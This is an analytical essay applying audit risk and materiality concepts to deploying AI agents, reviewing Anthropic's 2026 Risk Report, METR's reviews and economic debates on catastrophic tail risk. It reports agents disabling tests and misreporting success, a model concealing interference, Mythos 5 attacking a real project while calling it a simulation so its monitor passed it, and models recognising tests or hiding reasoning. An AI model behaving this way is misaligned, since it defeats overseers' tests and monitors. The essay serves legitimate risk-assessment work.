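| A mistake in the written rules, such as a 24-hour cancellation period where the hotels' contracts say 48 | The agent writes the fault, the reviewer passes it, and the examiner agrees | Check some changes against the contracts themselves |
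| The same underlying model in the agent and the reviewer | The reviewer misses the kinds of mistake that the agent makes | Use a different model as reviewer, and test it on the agent's own past faults |
| Tests that the agent can edit | The fix doesn't work, and the test that would show this no longer runs | Keep a second copy of the tests out of the agent's reach |
| One account that controls both the agent's permissions and the reviewer's power to block | One wrong setting removes both | Use separate accounts with different administrators |

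The second remedy is only partial, because two models from different developers may still share blind spots if they were trained on similar data. The company should compare their mistakes before treating them as independent.

A wrong belief can also be a common cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search that missed the January incident covered the runs where the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. A mistake about which runs had a connection could therefore both create the danger and hide the evidence of it.

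The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized the delay in finding the incidents. Casar notes in his letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident strengthens the criticism, since Anthropic found it only in August, about seven months later.

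In the incident that most worried Anthropic, the common cause was in the agent's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. The monitor read the same claim and treated the activity as permitted. So whatever led the model to describe the attack as harmless also made the monitor less likely to flag it. A miss rate measured on runs where the agent describes its surroundings accurately would be far too low for a run like this.

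### Error and fraud

Auditors face a version of this problem when they look for fraud. ISA 240, the international standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud, which the IAASB revised in 2025, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. A wrong amount is an error if a clerk mistyped it and fraud if the clerk falsified it to steal money. The difference matters for testing because people who commit fraud usually try to hide it, for example by forging documents, leaving transactions out of the books, lying to the auditor or enlisting others to confirm a false story. ISA 240 accepts that an auditor is more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error.

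A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor can't recognize the problem. Suppose a clerk mistypes one invoice in fifty. A random sample of 150 invoices has a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistakes, and an auditor who compares each invoice with its order will notice it. If the clerk instead forges one invoice in fifty, along with an order to match, the same sample is just as likely to include a forgery, but the auditor will pass it.

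Managers can do more damage than clerks because they can override controls. A manager can tell an employee to skip a check, or enter a false transaction directly in the ledger. ISA 240 treats this as a risk in every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors must therefore test journal entries, look for bias in management's estimates and ask whether unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose.

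Auditors also make their tests less predictable. They may examine an account that would normally be too small to check, change the timing of their work or arrive at a warehouse unannounced. And they look for evidence from outside the company. A bank's direct reply to the auditor is better evidence of a balance than a statement that passed through the finance department.

Applying these ideas to an agent requires asking only whether the cause of a fault also makes the fault harder to find, not whether the agent has intentions. The cause does hide the fault when an agent disables a failing test and reports that the job is done, but probably not when the booking agent garbles a date. Agents have hidden what they did in simulations. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment and concealed it.

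The assessor should therefore estimate detection risk separately for honest mistakes and for faults that the agent hides. Suppose hidden corner-cutting accounts for 10 percentage points of her 40% chance of a bad agent, and her tests would miss it 60% of the time. Ordinary mistakes account for the other 30 points, and she misses those 12.5% of the time:

Audit risk = 0.30 × 0.125 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0375 + 0.06 ≈ 9.8%

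Corner-cutting accounts for a quarter of the bad cases but more than 60% of the audit risk. More trials of the same kind would mostly reduce the audit risk from other causes, which is less than 40% of the total.

The maintenance agent's position is also rather like a manager's, because its job includes editing the tests that check its work. The company should have a person examine every change to the tests, permissions, logs or reviewer's instructions, much as an auditor pays special attention to journal entries. The company should also store the logs where the agent's account can't write to them.

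The company could get outside evidence by comparing its reservations each week with the hotels' arrival lists. If one of the agent's changes has been dropping bookings, the two won't match, whatever the agent reported. This comparison comes too late to prevent the fault, but it doesn't rely on the agent, the reviewer or the examiners, so it resembles the fourth barrier, which the common cause doesn't affect.

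### When an agent recognises the test

An unannounced visit to a warehouse works because the staff don't know it is coming, but an agent may be able to tell that it is being tested from the wording of a task, invented names or an unusually empty file system.

Suppose an agent commits serious faults at rate p in real work, but recognises a fraction r of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The assessor then sees a fault rate of (1 − r) × p, the same rate she would see if her examiners missed a fraction r of the faults. She needs about 20,800 clean trials if the agent recognises nine in ten, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

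Planted faults helped her measure how often examiners notice a fault, but she can't use them to find r. She can check the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although an agent may suspect a test without writing that down.

METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of evaluations may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Besides the company's own tests, the review used METR's measurement of how long a software task the model could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. This additional evidence is useful because Anthropic didn't produce it, but it shows more about what the model can do than about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

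Recognising a test can make an agent look either safer or less safe than it is. It may have made Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look less safe in Anthropic's recreated incident, where they took severely harmful actions only when they knew the setting was fake. Another agent might behave well because it has recognised the test. An assessor can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed safety margin, because she doesn't know which way the error goes.

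An agent's reasoning may also become less informative to read. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This is another shared cause, because a monitor that reads reasoning to catch bad actions and an assessor who reads it to find out whether the agent suspected a test would lose their evidence at the same time.

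Drawing trials from the real queue is the booking company's best protection. It can also tell the agent that some trials are tests, and compare the agent's behaviour in announced and unannounced trials. At one serious fault per 1,000 changes, it would take thousands of trials to detect a difference in the serious-fault rate. The assessor could instead compare something more common, such as how often the agent edits a test that its own change has just failed. If the agent does this in 1% of announced trials and 6% of unannounced ones, she should give its good results in announced trials very little weight.

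### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic used a factored argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. One part deals with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model with access to an organisation's systems deliberately interferes with them. The most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2.

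Anthropic defines a computation in a model as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model. A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it. Honest mistakes don't count, so the argument doesn't cover them.

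Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it directly. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code or training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

For these pathways, Anthropic adds up the risk from three types of misalignment:

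Covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

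Anthropic supports the argument with eight numbered claims. Claims 2 to 6 supply ratings for the factors:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction safeguards fail to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
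| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm: low (Claim 4) | Combined with chance: low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although it doesn't supply any single factor.

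The first and last factors in the formula roughly correspond to inherent risk and control risk. Unlike the audit risk model, the formula includes the size of the harm. But it has no counterpart to detection risk, the chance that Anthropic's own tests have missed something, so that uncertainty has to be included in the ratings.

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the summer 2025 models to be very low, but not fully negligible. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

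In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's claims on their own would imply a very low covered risk, but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice and points out that Claim 8 would prevent a lower total anyway, because if the risk from engineered misalignment is low, adding other risks can't make the sum very low.

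### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately get around the oversight the company uses to evaluate and contain it. It cites evaluations as evidence that its models are weak at this, because they did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

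Four of the other claims rely on this one because they depend on a lack of evidence of misalignment, which is reassuring only if the model can't hide that evidence. For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it has seen comes from models trying too hard to complete their tasks, and that it has no evidence of hidden misalignment. For Claim 3, it argues that it would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models and hasn't. For Claim 4, it makes a similar argument with less confidence. For Claim 5, it argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that monitors would catch at least one of them.

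The reasoning behind Claim 5 could be fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of catching any one attempt and the model makes ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the monitors have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one. But suppose the model uses the same method every time, and there is a 20% chance that the monitors can detect that method. They catch either all ten attempts or none, so their chance of catching at least one is still only 20%.

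The factors in the formula can also depend on Claim 1 together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and that the other figures are as follows:

| | Weak covert capabilities (95%) | Strong covert capabilities (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of severe, unnoticed misalignment | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to contain it | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of both | 0.2% | 16% |

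The overall chance of uncontained misalignment is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.16, or about 1%. Averaging each row first gives 2.9% and 13.5%, which multiply to 0.39%. The correct figure is two and a half times as high, and about 80% of it comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is false.

Anthropic admits that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but finds some of the evidence circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the evaluations and deliberately perform badly in them. He also objects to the argument that Anthropic would notice severe misbehaviour, because Anthropic didn't notice the attacks in its own cybersecurity exercises until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

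Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6 is about conditional probability. If unknown pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests and monitors have already failed to reveal it, so its safeguards should be less likely to contain it than their general record suggests. Anthropic partly allows for this by rating the mitigation only "somewhat likely", but Mowshowitz thinks even that is too optimistic.

The evidence for Claim 1 has also weakened over time. Anthropic published its report before reviewing the transcripts of the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's testing. The report covers models as of July. UK AISI's December findings suggest that at least one fact supporting the claim, that models struggle to do hard work without visible reasoning, is becoming less true.

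### METR's two reviews

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different access for each. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions. A section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

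The reviewers' agreement with the rating adds less support than a separate investigation would have. Reviewers who work from a company's report can find a bad inference in it, but they can't find an incident that the company missed. Any misleading evidence for Claim 1 could mislead both Anthropic and METR. The reviewers began before the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's.

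The November review dealt with a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

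Readers can't check most of the evidence behind that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it remained quite uncertain.

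A reviewer can agree with a risk rating and still find flaws in the argument for it, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR found that the company's survey of model use had too small a sample and provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

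METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the "very low" rating because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Neither depended on the survey, so they could support the conclusion even though the original argument was inadequate.

### What a rough factoring is good for

The best defence of Anthropic's approach is that it makes the weakest premise easier to find. In the February report, Anthropic put prior expectations about its models first and its alignment assessment second. In the August version, it begins with covert capabilities and acknowledges how many other claims depend on them. A reader who doubts the conclusion can go straight to that premise. Critics would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had only announced that the risk was low.

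Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true as accounting but doubts that it is useful, since nobody can measure the factors. He also thinks Anthropic concedes several objections without changing its conclusions. And he doubts that dealing with eight listed pathways is much evidence about an unlisted one. Anthropic knew those eight in advance and prepared for them, so they aren't a fair sample of the threats that might surprise it.

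These objections are strongest against using the formula to calculate a reassuring total. Several low ratings look like several reasons for confidence, even when they all depend on the same premise. If the total is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument may well be larger. But breaking the risk into factors is still useful for deciding what to investigate. In the invented example, halving the chance of strong covert capabilities cuts the overall risk by about 40%, while halving the ordinary failure rate of the safeguards, from 10% to 5%, cuts it by only about 10%. Different numbers would change those results, but an assessor can try several sets and see whether the same premise has the largest effect each time.

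She should also estimate the risk separately for the case where that premise is false. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", which makes some allowance for uncertainty, but a single rating for the whole argument doesn't show how bad things would be if Claim 1 failed.

The booking company can do this with its own blind spot. If the examiners can't recognise the fault in a quarter of the bad cases, audit risk is about 14%, of which 10 percentage points come from the blind spot. A manager who sees only the total might pay for another thousand trials, which wouldn't reduce those 10 points. If they are listed separately, he is more likely to pay for an examiner who knows the hotels' contracts.

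## Why materiality fails for catastrophic harm

The booking company allows one serious fault per 1,000 changes because it expects a serious fault to cost $20,000 on average. Suppose, however, that its agent also maintains a component that much larger travel companies copy into their own software. One change in 100,000 opens a hole in this component that lets attackers into all of those companies, and the damage comes to $500 million. At 10,000 changes a year, the expected loss is

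(10,000 ÷ 100,000) × $500 million = $50 million a year

That is 250 times the $200,000 a year the company agreed to bear. But an agent that commits no other serious faults would have about a 97% chance of passing even the stricter of the earlier tests, which allows no faults in 2,995 trials (0.99999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.97).

By the audit risk model's definitions, an assessor who approves the agent is right, because it commits serious faults at a hundredth of the tolerable rate. The mistake is in the tolerable rate itself, which limits the number of faults and relies on an average cost per fault that the company estimated from ordinary incidents.

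Lowering the limit doesn't help much. Keeping the expected loss from this fault to $200,000 a year would require the agent to commit it no more than once in 25 million changes. To show this with a detection risk of 5%, the assessor would need about 75 million clean trials, or 7,500 years of the agent's work.

Auditors can work with a materiality threshold because of several facts about company accounts. Most of these facts don't hold for an agent.

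### Losses without a ceiling

An error in a company's accounts usually has a maximum size. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, explains that a company generally can't overstate an account by more than the amount recorded in it. A company that reports $3 million of inventory can't have overstated it by $500 million. This limit doesn't apply to understatements, since a company may have left out debts far larger than those it reports, but it helps the auditor decide which accounts could matter.

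Nothing in the booking company's books limits the damage its agent can do. The losses may also follow a power law, in which large losses are rarer than small ones but far more common than a bell curve would predict. The chance that a fault costs more than x is then

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)ᵏ

Here m is the smallest loss that counts ($5,000 for the booking company), and k measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If k is greater than 1, the average loss is k × m ÷ (k − 1). If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing without limit as more come in.

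| k | Median fault | Average fault | Chance that a fault costs over $5 million | Share of the expected loss from those faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $7,100 | $10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 4/3 | $8,400 | $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | $9,400 | $55,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | $10,000 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly all |

The typical fault costs much the same in every row, while the average cost goes from $10,000 to infinity. The company's own average of $20,000 corresponds to a k of 4/3, but it has little hope of confirming that figure. At the tolerable rate, recording 100 serious faults would take ten years. Even then, k could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.07 to 1.59, which would put the average cost between about $13,000 and $75,000. If k is really 1.1, there is a 95% chance that none of the 100 faults cost more than $5 million, although faults that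 large account for half of the expected loss.

The worst fault so far is also a poor guide to the next record. With a k of 4/3, a fault that breaks the record will cost four times as much as the old record on average. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of environmental economics, describes this pattern in US hurricanes. The most intense hurricane on record beat the previous record by only about 1%. But Katrina, the most damaging hurricane since 1980, did 10% more damage than the second most damaging, which did 44% more than the third. Under a bell curve fitted to hurricane damage, only 1 storm in 100 would cost more than $31.1 billion, but 3 of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did.

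Nobody has enough records of agents' faults to know whether their costs follow a power law. It seems plausible that they do, because the cost of a bad change depends on how far it spreads, which may be to one hotel or to every system that uses the code. Real losses have some upper bound, and Conte and Kelly point out that an infinite estimate only means that the data contain few or no cases near it. But knowing that a bound exists is little help to a company that doesn't know where it is.

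Records also leave out kinds of harm that have never happened, and planted faults have the same limitation. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have occurred, those imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and propose that teams write detailed disaster scenarios for insurance underwriters to price.

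### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that discovers a material misstatement can restate its accounts. Investors who relied on the old figures may have lost money, but later readers get the right ones. The booking company can similarly reverse many of its agent's faults by restoring the old code and compensating the hotels. But it can't take back guests' travel records once a stranger has copied them, or reopen a hotel that went out of business.

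The tolerable rate is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide when harm is irreversible. A company that budgets for ten $20,000 faults a year can expect good and bad years to roughly cancel out. The $500 million fault would not happen in about nine years out of ten, but a single one would bankrupt the company, leaving no later good years to make up for it. The chance of at least one such fault within ten years is 63%.

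When harm is reversible, a decision-maker can also grant a permission, watch for trouble and withdraw the permission if the losses are too high. This works only if someone notices the trouble before the damage is done, and the earliest of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Whose losses the threshold ignores

The materiality threshold rises with a company's size, which makes sense for investors because a $500,000 error barely affects the value of a company that earns $1 billion. But a $500,000 loss harms a family-run hotel just as much when the company that caused it is large.

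The people an audit protects have also chosen their risk. The PCAOB requires auditors to address their report on a company's controls to its shareholders and board of directors. Shareholders receive the profits, can spread their money over many companies, and usually can't lose more than they invested. Hotels and guests have none of these advantages.

The company has promised to reimburse the victims, but if it is worth $20 million, it could pay only 4% of a $500 million loss. Its owners would bear about $2 million a year of the expected loss, and other people would bear about $48 million. If the company were worth only $2 million, its owners' expected loss would be about $200,000 a year, which is just within the limit. So the less a company could pay its victims, the more acceptable the risk would look when only its owners' losses are counted.

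An organisation may still decide that an action's benefits justify its risk, but those benefits can't make the risk negligible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* draws this distinction when discussing the tiny chance that a particle-collider experiment could cause a global disaster. A materiality threshold blurs the distinction, because a risk below the threshold drops out of the decision without anyone weighing it against the benefits.

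### One model in many companies

Auditors add up small errors within a company. Under the PCAOB's standard, they may leave a branch office out of an audit only if it couldn't plausibly cause a material misstatement, alone or together with other branches. Auditors don't add up errors across unrelated companies, and for financial accounts there is usually little need to.

Agents are different because thousands of companies may use the same model. Suppose 2,000 companies do, and each has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs it $100,000. Their expected combined loss is $2 million a year. If the faults are independent, about 20 companies have one in a typical year, and the combined loss almost never exceeds $4 million. If a single flaw in the model causes all the faults, the companies lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other year.

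In both cases, each company has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year, an expected loss of $1,000. That is small enough to ignore, and no amount of testing on its own software would tell the company which case it is in. A simultaneous failure would probably cost more than $200 million, because all 2,000 companies would be looking for engineers in the same week.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) explain that failures largely average out when the parts of a system fail independently, but a local failure can spread and dominate the total when the parts depend on one another. Their examples are the nineteenth-century potato famine, which was worse because farmers grew a single variety, and the 2008 financial crash. Data from the calm decades before the crash misled people who relied on historical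 statistics, because small fluctuations concealed how closely connected the banks had become.

They weren't writing about AI, but copies of one model are about as uniform as a crop can be. Companies may also receive a bad update at the same time. Simulated attacks on outsiders fell sharply between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and an equally large increase would affect every company that took the update.

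### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about how to weigh catastrophes of unknown probability, mostly in connection with climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result that he called the dismal theorem. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Future living standards are uncertain. Suppose their growth follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is, so people have to estimate its width from a finite number of observations.
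2. Allowing for every possible width produces a new curve with fatter tails. The probability of a disaster now falls only as a power of its size.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the formula economists commonly use, its value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster.
4. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and so is the case for setting money aside against disaster.

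More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes the problem. Disasters are rare by definition, so we learn the most from the data about ordinary outcomes and the least about the disasters that dominate the calculation.

Weitzman replaces the infinity with a finite result by putting a floor under living standards. The floor depends on the value a society places on its own survival, inferred from what it would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction. The result still grows without limit as that value rises, and he doubts that anyone can estimate the value to better than a factor of ten. In one of his examples, the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 1 in 200. People would then give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. With a value of 100 times yearly consumption, roughly what economists use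 for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

Analysts often discard outcomes below some small probability. He objects that this is arbitrary when those outcomes could decide the result, and his objection applies to materiality too. He thinks only strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage can legitimately avoid the problem. Auditors often have that knowledge, because the accounts limit many errors. Someone deploying an agent has it only if she can show what the agent cannot reach.

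Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few possible catastrophes besides climate change. He considered climate change more worrying than any of them, though he called this judgment little more than intuition.

### Nordhaus's reply

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argues that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many uncertain situations. A discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), sets out the objections in more detail.

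Nordhaus objects to the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as living standards approach zero. Suppose an asteroid might hit Earth and wipe out humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society that made this assumption would pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive, and he thinks a realistic formula should allow for that.

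The other objection is that the tail has to be very fat. In his simplified version, the result is infinite only if people's risk aversion, measured on a standard scale, is at least one more than the power law's k. He estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and by more than half in 1.1%. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With a k of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show and which is twice the value Weitzman used.

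This is useful evidence about the kinds of economic disaster that have already happened, but weaker evidence about unprecedented ones, which were Weitzman's main concern. Every country in the data suffered its disaster while most of the world could still trade and send aid.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of these arguments in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but replied that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on exactly how the analyst cuts off the tail. The power law for the agent's faults behaves the same way. If k is ½ and no fault can cost more than $500 million, the average fault costs about $1.6 million. If the maximum is $50 billion, the average is about $16 million. Even if the higher maximum were right, there would be roughly an even chance that none of the first 200 serious faults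 had cost more than $500 million, so the company couldn't rely on its records to show which maximum was right.

He also disputed the hope that people could wait to see how bad climate change becomes and then correct course. By his figures, about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years, and 20% after 1,000. He still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but to try many different assumptions about extremes and admit when the answer depended on them. Nordhaus (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finding no universal rule for when to apply such analysis.

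The dispute is still open for climate change. Conte and Kelly concluded in 2021 that the data are insufficient to establish whether the distribution of future living standards has a fat tail. Nordhaus is probably right that the result that expected loss is infinite needs strong assumptions, but the case against materiality doesn't depend on that result.

His own distinction between strong and weak tail dominance shows why. Under strong dominance, the best policy keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events. Under weak dominance, it settles down, but rare events still affect it a great deal. In his example, a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and forbids building within 100 metres of a fault line. If strong dominance holds, considering rarer earthquakes might push the distance to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without end. The booking company faces only weak dominance,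 since a $500 million loss has a finite expected value, but a limit that leaves out that loss is still wrong by a factor of 250.

Economists have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models scenarios that include an AI takeover, and finds that a planner acting for humanity as a whole would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction.

### The argument from ruin

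Taleb and colleagues reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of "ruin", an outcome from which the system can't recover, as when a gambler loses his last dollar. Small risks of ruin accumulate, even though each may look reasonable on its own. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance is 63% after 10,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000. The booking company's agent would reach 10,000 exposures in one year and 30,000 in three.

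They also argue that the harm from ruin is effectively infinite because it lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. If an action might cause global ruin, they would require whoever proposes it to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, because the less anyone knows about the most extreme outcomes, the more probable ruin may be.

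Taleb and colleagues apply the strict rule only to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. This is their reply to the obvious criticism that the rule would forbid everything, since nothing is completely safe. A pedestrian's fatal mistake in crossing a road, for example, doesn't kill everyone else. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but use ordinary risk management for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local.

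This narrows the rule, but it is still hard to judge which actions could cause ruin. Weitzman, who took extreme risks very seriously, thought a disaster from modified crops was much less likely than one from climate change. He argued that countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and that plants bred for traits people want are unlikely to outcompete wild ones.

A theory that treats ruin as infinitely bad also has trouble with Nordhaus's asteroid example, because it would justify spending almost everything to reduce a tiny risk. It gives no guidance when both choices carry some risk of ruin. For example, an agent that repairs security holes might cause a catastrophe, but so might leaving the holes open.

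Repeated risk eventually leads to ruin if it stays the same each time, but not necessarily if it falls. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%, however long the activity goes on. A decision-maker who learns from small failures and tightens the safeguards may reduce risk in this way. She needs evidence that the risk is falling, though, and an absence of catastrophes so far is very weak evidence of that.

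Legal writers disagree about how much precaution to take with AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would hold back extraordinary benefits. It also discusses Sunstein, whom Taleb and colleagues count among their opponents. For catastrophic risks, Sunstein favors choosing the least costly way to reach a given level of protection, without requiring a cost-benefit analysis to justify the protection.

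By its own terms, the strict rule doesn't apply to the booking company, because the world would recover from a $500 million loss even though it would destroy the company and some of its customers. The risk still accumulates with repeated exposure, and the hotels could reasonably object to an agent that takes a small chance with their survival 10,000 times a year. A developer whose models could help cause harm on a global scale is much closer to the case Taleb and colleagues have in mind.

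### What an audit of controls can repair

Auditing handles these problems better than the audit risk formula suggests. Auditors already consider more than the size of an error, as the SEC staff instructs in its bulletin on materiality. At many listed US companies, they also give a separate opinion on the company's controls, for which they consider errors that could happen as well as those that did.

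Under *AS 2201*, that opinion depends on whether the company has a "material weakness". This is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in its controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through without anyone preventing or detecting it in time. Several features of the test would help with agents:

- **Potential harm counts.** A material weakness can exist even if the accounts are correct. The auditor judges a flaw by how large a misstatement it could allow, considering the sums exposed to it, and need not put a percentage on the likelihood.
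- **A clean record isn't enough.** The auditor has to test a control directly, and can't infer that it works because she found no misstatements.
- **One weakness decides the result.** The auditor must give an adverse opinion if she finds a single material weakness, however good the other controls are.

An assessor who used this test would reach a different conclusion about the booking company. She would ask what could go wrong with the shared component and find that the automated reviewer is the only check on a bad change before it reaches the companies that use the component. The reviewer's good score on the planted faults is far from showing that it would stop this particular fault. With $500 million at risk, she could report a material weakness even after 2,995 clean trials.

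The repair is incomplete, mainly because of the words "reasonable possibility". The PCAOB takes its definition of that phrase from an accounting standard whose lowest category of likelihood is "remote", and remote events don't count as reasonably possible. The fault in the example has a chance of about 10% a year, which an auditor would probably not call remote. If it were a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 1,000 a year, she might well call it remote, and she would then have no duty to test the controls against it. The expected loss would still be $500,000 a year, two and a half times the limit.

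An organisation that borrows the materiality test for agents can drop the requirement of a reasonable possibility when the potential harm is more than the people affected could recover from. It would then judge the agent by its worst credible loss, which is the largest harm the agent could cause with the permissions it holds, however unlikely. A loss could reasonably count as credible if somebody can describe, step by step, how the agent could use its permissions to cause it. Without that limit, the organisation would have to guard against every imaginable disaster, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

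A test for catastrophic harm also has to count losses to everyone. An auditor of controls is concerned with errors in one company's accounts, where a $500 million loss to other companies may appear only to the extent that the company is liable for it. Even a careful organisation can't tell whether a flaw in its agent's model would affect thousands of others on the same day. Only the model's developer, or a regulator with reports from many companies, could add up the losses. No review of controls will find a route to disaster that nobody has imagined, although limiting what the agent can access may block some of those routes anyway.

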